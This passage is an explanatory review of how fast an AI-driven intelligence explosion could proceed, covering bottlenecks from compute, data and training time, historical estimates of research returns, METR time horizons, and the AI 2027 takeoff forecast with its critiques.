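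The first model has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should leave the estimate of σ roughly unchanged. Instead, the estimate drops from 2.58 to about zero. The 2.58 estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. One alternative method gives 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and, with equal weights, implies a ceiling of about 300, whereas 2.58 implies no ceiling.

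According to Whitfill and Wu, if σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion requires the returns to research effort, r, to exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is below 1, unlimited growth requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. But this condition applies to growth that never stops accelerating. A ceiling of 32 would rule out such growth and still allow software to improve much faster than it does now, as long as enough improvements remained to be found.

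Data could also run short, although a ceiling on speed is harder to derive from this. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data and on tasks with answers that a computer can check. This suits AI research, where agents can test many changes quickly, but fields such as biology may depend on slow and costly feedback from the real world. A data shortage might therefore slow gains in general capability more than the loop in which AI improves AI.

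### Training time

Some work has to happen in sequence, however many researchers there are. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights are of this kind, so running more copies of an AI system doesn't produce them any sooner. But a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could go through a year of successive insights in under four days.

Training runs are harder to shorten because, as Trammell points out, each step has to wait for earlier ones. More compute lets developers do more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

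Ord studies how such delays affect the feedback loop, using a model in which capability rises in steps that each take one generation time. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit over the steps.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which infinitely many doublings of computer speed fit into four years. If AI systems did the work of making computers faster, each doubling of speed would halve the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, the later ones would take one year, six months, three months and so on, for a total of four years. If successive generations instead took 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the times would still shrink towards zero, but their total would have no limit. Only finitely many generations could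 then happen by any given date, each adding a finite amount, so capability would stay finite even if each generation were vastly better than the last.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth for the same reason, and Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. The loops in AI development take anywhere from decades (a new way of printing chips) to months (better methods of training from scratch) to seconds (changes to the software around a model). But the fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

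This minimum does not by itself set a ceiling on speed, because the gain per generation could keep growing. Even if every loop takes a month, growth could accelerate from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%. Ord warns that AI research running at ten times the human pace would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion even without further acceleration.

A ceiling on speed also requires a limit on the gain per generation. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so ten years of progress at that rate is a factor of 10^10. Today's three-month training runs would allow four generations in a year. To fit ten years of progress into that year, each generation would have to improve on the last by a factor of 10^2.5, or about 316. The table gives the gain per generation for other cases.

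| Progress made in one year | 4 generations a year | 12 generations a year | 52 generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (the recent pace) | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.05-fold |
| 3 years | 5.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 10 years | 316-fold | 6.8-fold | 1.6-fold |

Forethought treats a thousandfold increase in effective compute as equal to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A 316-fold gain is about five sixths of that jump on a logarithmic scale, so developers would have to make most of such a jump every three months. Making three years of progress in one year looks much less demanding, because each new model would need 5.6 times the effective compute of the last, a gain that takes about nine months at the recent pace.

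### Ways round the training delay

Developers could reduce the delay from retraining by making training faster. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much delay would remain. It assumes that, after full automation, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, developers must also halve the training time. They can do this by using one more doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model on half the compute, instead of a better model on the same compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

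The delay from retraining matters more when acceleration is fast. If one doubling of software were otherwise enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would make it take two doublings. The estimate also assumes that developers can spread a training run over more chips as needed, and Forethought accepts that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't.

A second calculation in the same research note gives a longer delay. In it, AI research becomes fully automated while a training run still takes 100 days, and developers then divide their compute between finding better algorithms and continually retraining their model. The table compares the modeled time until software becomes infinite, with and without retraining.

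| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining roughly triples the duration in the 100-day case and doubles it in the 30-day case. The delay is much longer than 20% because training is still slow when the explosion begins, whereas in the first calculation developers have already shortened training gradually as progress sped up. The delay therefore depends on whether full automation arrives suddenly or after a long period of faster progress.

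Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under 10 months, unless training becomes shorter beforehand or other improvements are large. This is a judgement based on simple models, not a strict minimum. Both calculations assume that training time keeps falling, which is why they can reach infinity despite Ord's theorem. If training time stopped falling at, say, two weeks, progress could still be very fast, but the models would no longer apply.

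Developers can also improve an existing model through post-training, such as fine-tuning it or teaching it to use tools, which takes much less time than training a new model from scratch. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that selected post-training improvements are each equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold per year, each improvement is equivalent to roughly 8 to 18 months of progress. Chan and colleagues agree that post-training and more efficient training could avoid the delay, but say it is unclear how much either can help.

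Forethought's figure for the fastest possible progress, 100 times the recent pace or about one doubling a day, depends on these short loops. In an appendix to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought argues that software might double this fast because developers could implement and test some post-training improvements within a day. For chip production, Forethought cites fruit flies as evidence that nature can copy computing machinery (brains) very quickly, since their numbers can double in about a day under good conditions.

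The appendix also gives reasons for a lower speed. Improvements from post-training will eventually become harder to find, and the time needed to train new models will then limit progress. Factories might need longer to make useful chips than fruit flies need to make brains, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs.

Software also can't double daily while the loop takes three months. Each generation would have to deliver about 90 doublings, a factor of roughly 10^27, but Forethought expects software to improve by a factor of only about 10^12 in total.

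Forethought calls a 100-fold speed-up a theoretical limit in the main text, but the appendix says that progress could conceivably be 100 times as fast "or faster", since AI might find post-training improvements in less than a day.

### The lowest valid ceiling

When several ceilings apply to the same quantity at the same time, the lowest one sets the limit. To compare the ceilings above, the table converts them into years of AI progress per calendar year with the stock of chips fixed. It uses Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software provided half of recent progress, so software improving 32 times as fast counts as 16 years of progress per year. The table also assumes that no work is duplicated and that ideas don't get harder to find, to keep the first two kinds of ceiling on the high side.

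| Scarce input | Uncertain parameter | Ceiling, in years of progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour, with 90% of tasks automated | σ between tasks = 0 | 5 |
| | σ between tasks = 0.5 | 50 |
| | σ between tasks = 0.61 | 183 |
| Experiment compute, with equal weights | ρ = −0.4 | 2.8 |
| | ρ = −0.2 | 16 |
| Training time, with at most a tenfold gain per generation | Generation time of three months | 4 |
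| | Generation time of one month | 12 |

Which ceiling binds depends on the parameters. If σ between tasks is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, training time binds, and cutting the generation time from three months to one raises the limit from 4 to 12. If ρ is −0.4 instead, experiment compute binds at 2.8, and faster training makes no difference. The two elasticities are separate, so evidence that automated tasks can make up for human ones doesn't show that labour can make up for compute.

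The rule applies only to ceilings whose assumptions are true. Nobody has shown that a tenfold gain per generation is the most developers can achieve, so the last two rows are illustrations. The ceiling set by experiment compute would rise in proportion to the number of chips.

The smallest published figure may rest on a false assumption, so it is a poor guide to the limit. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, taken as σ = 0, would give the lowest ceiling, because extra labour could not speed up software progress without more experiments. Their first estimate would imply no ceiling from experiment compute.

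## Estimates from the historical record of AI progress

Below any ceiling, whether a takeoff speeds up or fades depends mainly on r, the returns to research effort. Researchers estimate r from periods of steady growth by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input.

The estimate of r, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, can be above or below 1 depending on what counts as input. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show this using OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They estimate that the software efficiency of language models grew at 1.1 a year (a natural-log rate, equivalent to a threefold gain each year). OpenAI's staff grew at 0.85, so if staff were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. But OpenAI's spending on compute grew at 1.3, and compute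 took about two thirds of the research budget. Weighting each input by its share of spending gives input growth of 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, which lowers r to 0.96.

The software data are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models to tenfold for all stages of development. With input growth of 1.15, those two figures give r values of 0.35 and 2.0.

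### Published values of r

Computer chess has the best record. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used data from 2013 to 2024 on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each new version improves its play. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the researchers converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

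| Source | Field | r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Stockfish's efficiency and number of tests over time |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Average efficiency growth and number of papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Average efficiency growth and number of papers |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software in general | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision, adjusted by judgement |
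| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI at fixed performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Four efficiency estimates and staff growth at AI companies |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, the chess and Tadepalli ranges are 95% intervals, and Davidson and Houlden's is the span of values they fed into their simulation, so none of these ranges is a pair of upper and lower bounds.

Chess is the only field in the table with a detailed record of output over time. The growth equation has three unknown constants, so fitting it takes at least four measurements of efficiency. For vision and language models, researchers have only a single average growth rate. They start from a broad guess about the constants and update it on that one figure, which is why the intervals are so wide. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight because its data are more detailed, although chess engines are less similar to the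 systems whose takeoff is in question. The same method gave median values above 1 for programs that solve logic problems and programs for linear programming, but the data could not exclude a value below 1 for either.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research input. Residual connections, a standard part of today's language models, came from computer vision research, so a count of papers on language leaves out some of the research that improved language models. Ho and Whitfill think a broader measure would probably raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. Erdil and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that in many fields no measure of input explains the data much better than assuming that input has no effect.

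The values in the table also measure different things. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already allows for a fixed stock of compute for experiments, while Ho and Whitfill's 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language models do not. Ho and Whitfill say that if labour accounts for only a third of research input and compute stays fixed, all their estimates should be divided by three, which gives about 0.4 for vision and 0.6 for language models. Davidson and Houlden also started from vision data, but they gave labour a weight of a half and doubled r to account for gains in capability. Most of the gap between 0.4 and 1.2 therefore comes from judgements about compute and capability that the historical data don't settle.

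### Tadepalli's two conditions

In October 2026, Tadepalli used historical data to test the two conditions for a software intelligence explosion in a model where people always do some of the research. One condition concerns AI systems' efficiency (how much research work they do per unit of compute), and the other concerns their capability (the share of research tasks they can do at all).

In the long run, whether progress accelerates depends on whichever grows more slowly, the amount of AI labour or the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI systems learned to do more kinds of task but never became more efficient, a fixed stock of chips would support a fixed amount of AI labour, spread over more and more tasks. Progress would then slow, because ideas get harder to find and the workforce wouldn't be growing. If AI labour grew quickly but people still had to do the same share of the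 tasks, human labour would limit the pace of research.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, as in other estimates of r. Capability returns are the rate at which the human-labour ceiling rises, divided by the growth rate of research input.

Capability is hard to measure because nobody outside the companies has a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but it published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that a system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.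 The work left for people is then the share of all working hours spent on longer tasks.

To find out how fast that share shrinks, Tadepalli fits a curve to the human completion times of METR's test tasks. Above four hours, the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), with k at about 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore removes 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work that only people could do before. Capability returns are

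k × s × (growth of the time horizon) / [(1 − σ) × (growth of research input)]

where s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software, since extra training compute wouldn't be available in an explosion driven by software alone. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, matters because the ceiling rises faster when AI work can more easily replace human work.

| Input | Central value | Range | Main evidence |
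|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, per year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Weighted average of four estimates |
| Growth of research labour, per year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Staff numbers at AI companies since late 2022 |
| Growth of the time horizon, per year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's tests since 2023 |
| Software's share of horizon growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency and training compute |
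| Fall in the share of longer tasks (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Human completion times for 96 tasks |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Economic models of automation |

With the central values, efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, and capability returns are about 3.45. Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, only the capability ratio did in 37%, only the efficiency ratio did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws.

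The growth rate of efficiency contributes more uncertainty than the other five inputs combined. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five others would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in 85% of the draws in the top fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

The four estimates behind that growth rate range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The highest is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after Tadepalli removes the effect of better hardware. Estimates from the training of language models and vision models are 0.99 and 0.92. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of compute. Tadepalli gives the price estimate half the weight and splits the rest equally among the other three. The price estimate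 alone would put efficiency returns at about 1.4, and the lowest estimate alone would put them at 0.1.

### Why 49% is not a probability

The 49% is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. It would be a probability only if those ranges and the model described how likely each possibility is. Tadepalli says that even someone who takes the model literally can't derive a precise probability, because the data are noisy and come from past rather than current AI development.

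The data also cover different periods, with the staff figures beginning in late 2022 and the price data running from April 2024 to November 2025. The model leaves out compute for experiments. Counting it as a research input would raise input growth to about 1.15, the top of Tadepalli's range, and lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8. In the other direction, the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, because an AI system that became better than any human at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient at that task.

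Because the central value is so close to 1, small changes in the inputs move many draws from one side of 1 to the other. But a takeoff with r barely above 1 would accelerate so slowly that it would look much like steady growth. At r = 1.07, even with no penalty for duplicated work, each doubling of efficiency takes only about 4% less time than the one before. The pace would rise tenfold only after about 51 doublings, more than the 40 or so that Forethought expects software to have left.

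Tadepalli's conditions concern where recent trends lead in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop already sustains itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop therefore seems too weak for now, but the same evidence suggests it has been getting stronger.

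### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues project from historical values of r that the pace of AI progress would reach ten times today's in about a year and a half. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimates, averaged over vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace rises tenfold after about eight and a half doublings, which they round up to nine.

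This projection uses central estimates and is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It holds only if AI research is fully automated, r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears. The last two conditions make the projection faster, but starting from today's pace makes it slower. Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to make software progress about eight times faster immediately, and from that pace the same nine doublings would take about two months. However, the 90% intervals for r extend down to 0.73 for vision and 0.38 for reinforcement learning, and at those values progress would slow down. It would also slow down if Ho and Whitfill's reduction for fixed compute is right, since r would then be a little under 0.5.

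The estimate of λ, 1.40, is also a problem. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, as though they never duplicated each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say the data aren't enough to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. A reliable ratio may be enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but the speed also depends on λ. With the same r and λ at 1, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months. With λ at 0.6, the value in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, it takes about 37 months, roughly twice as long as with λ at 1.40.

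### What the past leaves open

Nearly all the data come from a time when people did the research. The language-model data on efficiency end in 2023, and as late as March 2026 AI completed only 1% of Anthropic's research and development with just high-level supervision. Staff numbers measured research labour tolerably well in those years but do so poorly now, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute companies use to run AI for research. An estimate that used 2026 efficiency gains and 2026 staff numbers would attribute the work of AI agents to people and make r too high. The growth equation has a track record only in economies where inputs rose by a few percent a year, far more slowly than they would after full automation.

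Past growth in compute is also hard to separate from gains in software. Davidson suggests in an online comment that researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, because nobody could have looked for them earlier. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would reach no new scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one such improvement, and it helps a great deal in large training runs but little in small ones. One estimate that Tadepalli cites puts the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 6,930, with a factor of 2,700 coming from changes that depend on scale and a factor of 2.6 from all other changes.

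Chan and colleagues conclude that this confusion makes historical estimates of r too high for a takeoff with fixed compute, which by itself would make them roughly upper bounds. But most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training and better tools around the model, which could make them too low. Researchers haven't measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

A finite record can't show whether growth will reach infinity at a finite date, because a curve that does and a curve that doesn't could look alike over the whole record. In Ord's example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% might be the start of a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but it also fits e^(0.05t²), which accelerates forever and is finite on every date.

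The acceleration could also be temporary. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI speeds up work on one part of the software but not another. Progress jumps while the first part improves, then slows as the other part comes to account for most of the cost. Some parts are also close to their limits. If the low-level code that runs on chips already achieves half of the possible performance, its performance can at most double. A few years of r above 1 would therefore be weak evidence that r will stay above 1.

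### How the scale changes the curve

Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the units. Chess engines have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and Ord points out that the same engines' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, and neither measure is obviously the right one.

Measuring the same progress on a different scale can even produce an infinity. Suppose an AI system fails at 40% of one-hour tasks, then 30% a year later, then 20%, 10% and finally none. Its success rate rises by 10 percentage points a year, from 60% to 100%, but its average working time between failures goes from 2.5 hours to 3.3, 5, 10 and then infinity. The infinity means only that the system has become reliable at one-hour tasks.

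The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure software efficiency. If researchers replaced their measure with its square, its growth rate would double and so would r. The growth equation fixes the scale by assuming that doubling software efficiency doubles the effective number of AI researchers. This is exact when software efficiency means running more copies on the same chips. But most estimates for AI use training efficiency, and no one knows how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Davidson and Houlden double r based on a judgement about that number.

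METR's time horizon has the same problem. Ord compares it to the average time between failures, and notes that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks tested. Such a system might still learn slowly or lack originality. Even so, the horizon is the most common evidence that AI progress is exponential or faster. It doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or about every 131 days when measured from 2023.

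The long-run trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. In January 2026, METR published a note on the limits of these estimates by one of the time horizon paper's main authors. It gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Errors of that size matter little to a trend that covers several orders of magnitude, but they matter a lot to a claim that the trend has recently accelerated. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so if METR has misjudged their length, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be wrong.

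METR says the current version of the measure can't estimate horizons beyond 16 hours of human time, the length of its longest test tasks. Tadepalli's calibration shows how estimates near that limit can mislead. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the hours in the set of tasks used to fit k. Given that figure, the model implies that a system with a 16-hour horizon could do about 88% of all research work. But research projects can last for months, and no task in the set has a measured length above 18.5 hours. The distribution of task lengths reflects the nature of research, but also METR's practice of mostly building tasks that it expects models to manage within a year or two.

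Tadepalli's ratio uses only the rate at which the human share shrinks, so an error in the level of that share doesn't directly affect it. But the rate is also uncertain. The value of 1.31 for k is based on 15 tasks, and it drops to 0.52 if the fit starts at one hour instead of four. Capability returns would then be about 1.4 instead of 3.45, which is still above 1 but by a much smaller margin.

A system also probably can't do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. According to METR's note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Tadepalli replies that the choice of success rate doesn't matter, because horizons at 50% and 80% have doubled equally fast. But METR derives both from the same two-parameter curve, so their agreement is weaker support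 than it looks. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because a system that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

Forecasts nevertheless depend on horizons far beyond 16 hours. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the trend since 2024, in which horizons have doubled about every three months, to AI systems that complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Forecasts also depend heavily on whether the doubling time keeps getting shorter. According to METR's note, changing the single parameter that controls this in one well-known forecasting model moves the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean, because a person on a three-year project works with colleagues and hears regularly from a manager, while none of METR's tasks includes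 another person.

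## Expert forecasts and surveys of takeoff speed

Historical data do not settle whether r is above or below 1, so forecasters have to rely heavily on judgement. The best-known forecast is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which supports *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in under a year. *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people alone would need to get from one level of AI capability to the next, then divides that time by the speed-up that AI provides.

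### How the AI 2027 forecast works

The forecast has four milestones. A superhuman coder matches the best human coder at an AI company, but works faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researcher, and artificial superintelligence is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

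For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland define the human-only time as how long the company's human researchers would take to reach the next milestone without AI doing any of the research. They assume that the number of researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed, and that training runs can't get any larger. The multiplier is how many times faster software progress runs with AI's help than without it.

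| Step | Human-only years (median) | 80% interval | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 1.5–10, if not 0 | 5 and 25 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3–380 | 25 and 250 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 2.4–1,000,000 | 250 and 2,000 | 0.16 |

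In the second step, a constant multiplier of 25 would turn 19 human-only years into 19/25 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. But AI keeps improving along the way, so the multiplier rises. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially, which means that the multiplier is 25 × 10^p when a fraction p of the work is complete. The time for the whole step is then

(19/25) × (1 − 1/10)/ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years

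or about 3.6 months, which matches their published median. The code for their companion forecast of arrival dates also interpolates by the fraction of work completed. If the multiplier rose exponentially with calendar time instead, the step would take only about 2.3 months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give 56 years as the 90th percentile for the calendar time of this step, which looks like a misprint. Their simulation doesn't vary the multipliers, so by the same calculation 380 human-only years should take about 6 calendar years. Six years also fits their 90th percentile for the date of the milestone, which is 2034.

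The human-only medians add up to well over a century, but the forecast has all three steps happening in about a year. This doesn't imply a takeoff speed above 100, because a human-only year probably contains much less progress than a recent calendar year. A human-only year is a year of work by a fixed staff with fixed compute, while ideas get harder to find. Recent progress came from rapidly growing staff and compute.

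### Where the inputs come from

The 19 years follow from two guesses. First, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes about 10 years of research effort to build an AI system as good as the median researcher at a leading company, and 5 more to match the best one. Total effort grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. By definition, a superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, measured in doublings of the value of their work. Second, they assume that this takes twice as many doublings of effort. Effort then has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19 years.

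If the step from the median researcher to the best took 10 years instead of 5, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for that step is 1 to 25 years, which accounts for nearly all of the range from 2.3 to 380. The interval for the last step is even wider because it combines the uncertainty in this step with a guess about how much further away superintelligence is.

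Lifland calls the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them (episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, 2026).

The multiplier of 25 relies partly on small surveys. One asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of the compute, and their median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on compute. Extrapolating to a thirtieth of the compute gives 22%, so making every researcher 30 times as fast would speed up progress about sevenfold. They then adjusted for having 30 times as many researchers, all as good as the best but less varied, which raised the estimate to 26. A second method, using interviews with five current or former staff of leading AI companies, gave 24. A third, which multiplied guesses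 about separate advantages of AI researchers, gave 417, which they set aside as too high.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's inputs imply much higher returns to research effort than Davidson and Houlden's. In their central case, each doubling of effort doubles the multiplier about four times, whereas Davidson and Houlden's central r is 1.2. Davidson and Houlden double r to account for gains in capability, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is too little, because older methods may not be able to produce some abilities at any scale. They compare this to chess, where billions of years of study wouldn't make Magnus Carlsen as good as the best engines.

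Kokotajlo and Lifland's median of about a year means they thought a longer takeoff was as likely as a shorter one. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027, three months after the assumed date of the superhuman coder, to after 2100. Their forecast assumes no growth in training compute, which slows the predicted takeoff, but its other inputs are central guesses, so it is not a lower bound on speed.

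### The objection from Amdahl's law

Multipliers in the hundreds or thousands seem to conflict with Amdahl's law, since any part of research that AI doesn't speed up should limit the overall speed-up. Newman (2025) argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such multipliers require almost every detail of AI research to get faster. Newman says that in practice the law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

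Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They argue that even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments, because researchers would learn more from each one. Newman replies that AI research also includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and many other activities, and that choosing better experiments can't make up for delays in all of them.

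In the comments on Newman's post, one of the forecasters replied that the multipliers already account for bottlenecks. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but software progress only fivefold. For the later milestones, the main reply was that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as the best people at every part of the job, so no human tasks remain to slow it down. Newman conceded that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

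Even with this concession, the speed of takeoff is still uncertain. If one part of AI research is very hard to automate, the superhuman AI researcher will arrive later, and the first step could take much longer than four human-only years. The multiplier of 25 also depends on a guess about how much scarce compute for experiments would slow such a researcher.

Newman also points out that the forecast is a chain of guesses, most of which have no independent check. Confidence in the result should therefore be lower than in any single guess.

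### How the forecast changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced the forecast with a larger model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model includes growth in compute and separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Faster coding helps less and less when compute for experiments is scarce. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so the forecasters expect taste to drive any very fast takeoff.

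Lifland told the AXRP podcast that progress accelerates if m is greater than β. Here m is the number of times research effort doubles, through better research taste, when software efficiency doubles, and β is the number of times cumulative effort must double for efficiency to double again. This is the same as the condition λ > β in the growth equation, except that effort grows through better taste rather than more researchers.

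In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30% less time than the one before. With Lifland's central values in the new model, better research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. Nobody had measured that rate directly, so the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved from average to top human performance at other skills.

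Taste alone produces acceleration in 38% of the simulations. By coincidence, the model also gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the AI 2027 median. The median takeoff is slower than before, but very slow takeoffs are also less likely, because growing compute keeps progress going when better software isn't enough to sustain it.

The forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. The model gave Lifland a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of an automated coder, a system that can replace a company's human coders. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years for the same step and an 80th percentile of about ten years. These figures aren't directly comparable with the one-year median in AI 2027, which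 starts from the more capable superhuman coder.

A mid-2026 update by the AI Futures Project takes into account that developers have to train a model before they can benefit from better software. This makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Based on preliminary tests, Lifland also slightly raised the estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which makes the predicted takeoff faster.

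In a quarter of the simulations, one of the three forecasters in the update also sets a six-month minimum on the time from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The minimum represents unknown steps that have to happen in sequence. It isn't a ceiling on speed, because the forecaster gives only a 25% chance that such a limit exists.

All the forecasts in the update assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. This biases them towards faster takeoffs, but it doesn't make them upper bounds, because the forecasters could still underestimate what is feasible.

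### What AI researchers expect

Interviews show which obstacles researchers take seriously, but they provide few numerical estimates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. The most common constraint was compute, which came up in 11 interviews, while data came up in five.

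Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Some company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. More sceptical participants replied that companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate, and company researchers said that strong believers in AI tend to leave academia for company jobs. The groups could therefore differ because company researchers are better informed, because believers are more likely to join companies, or both.

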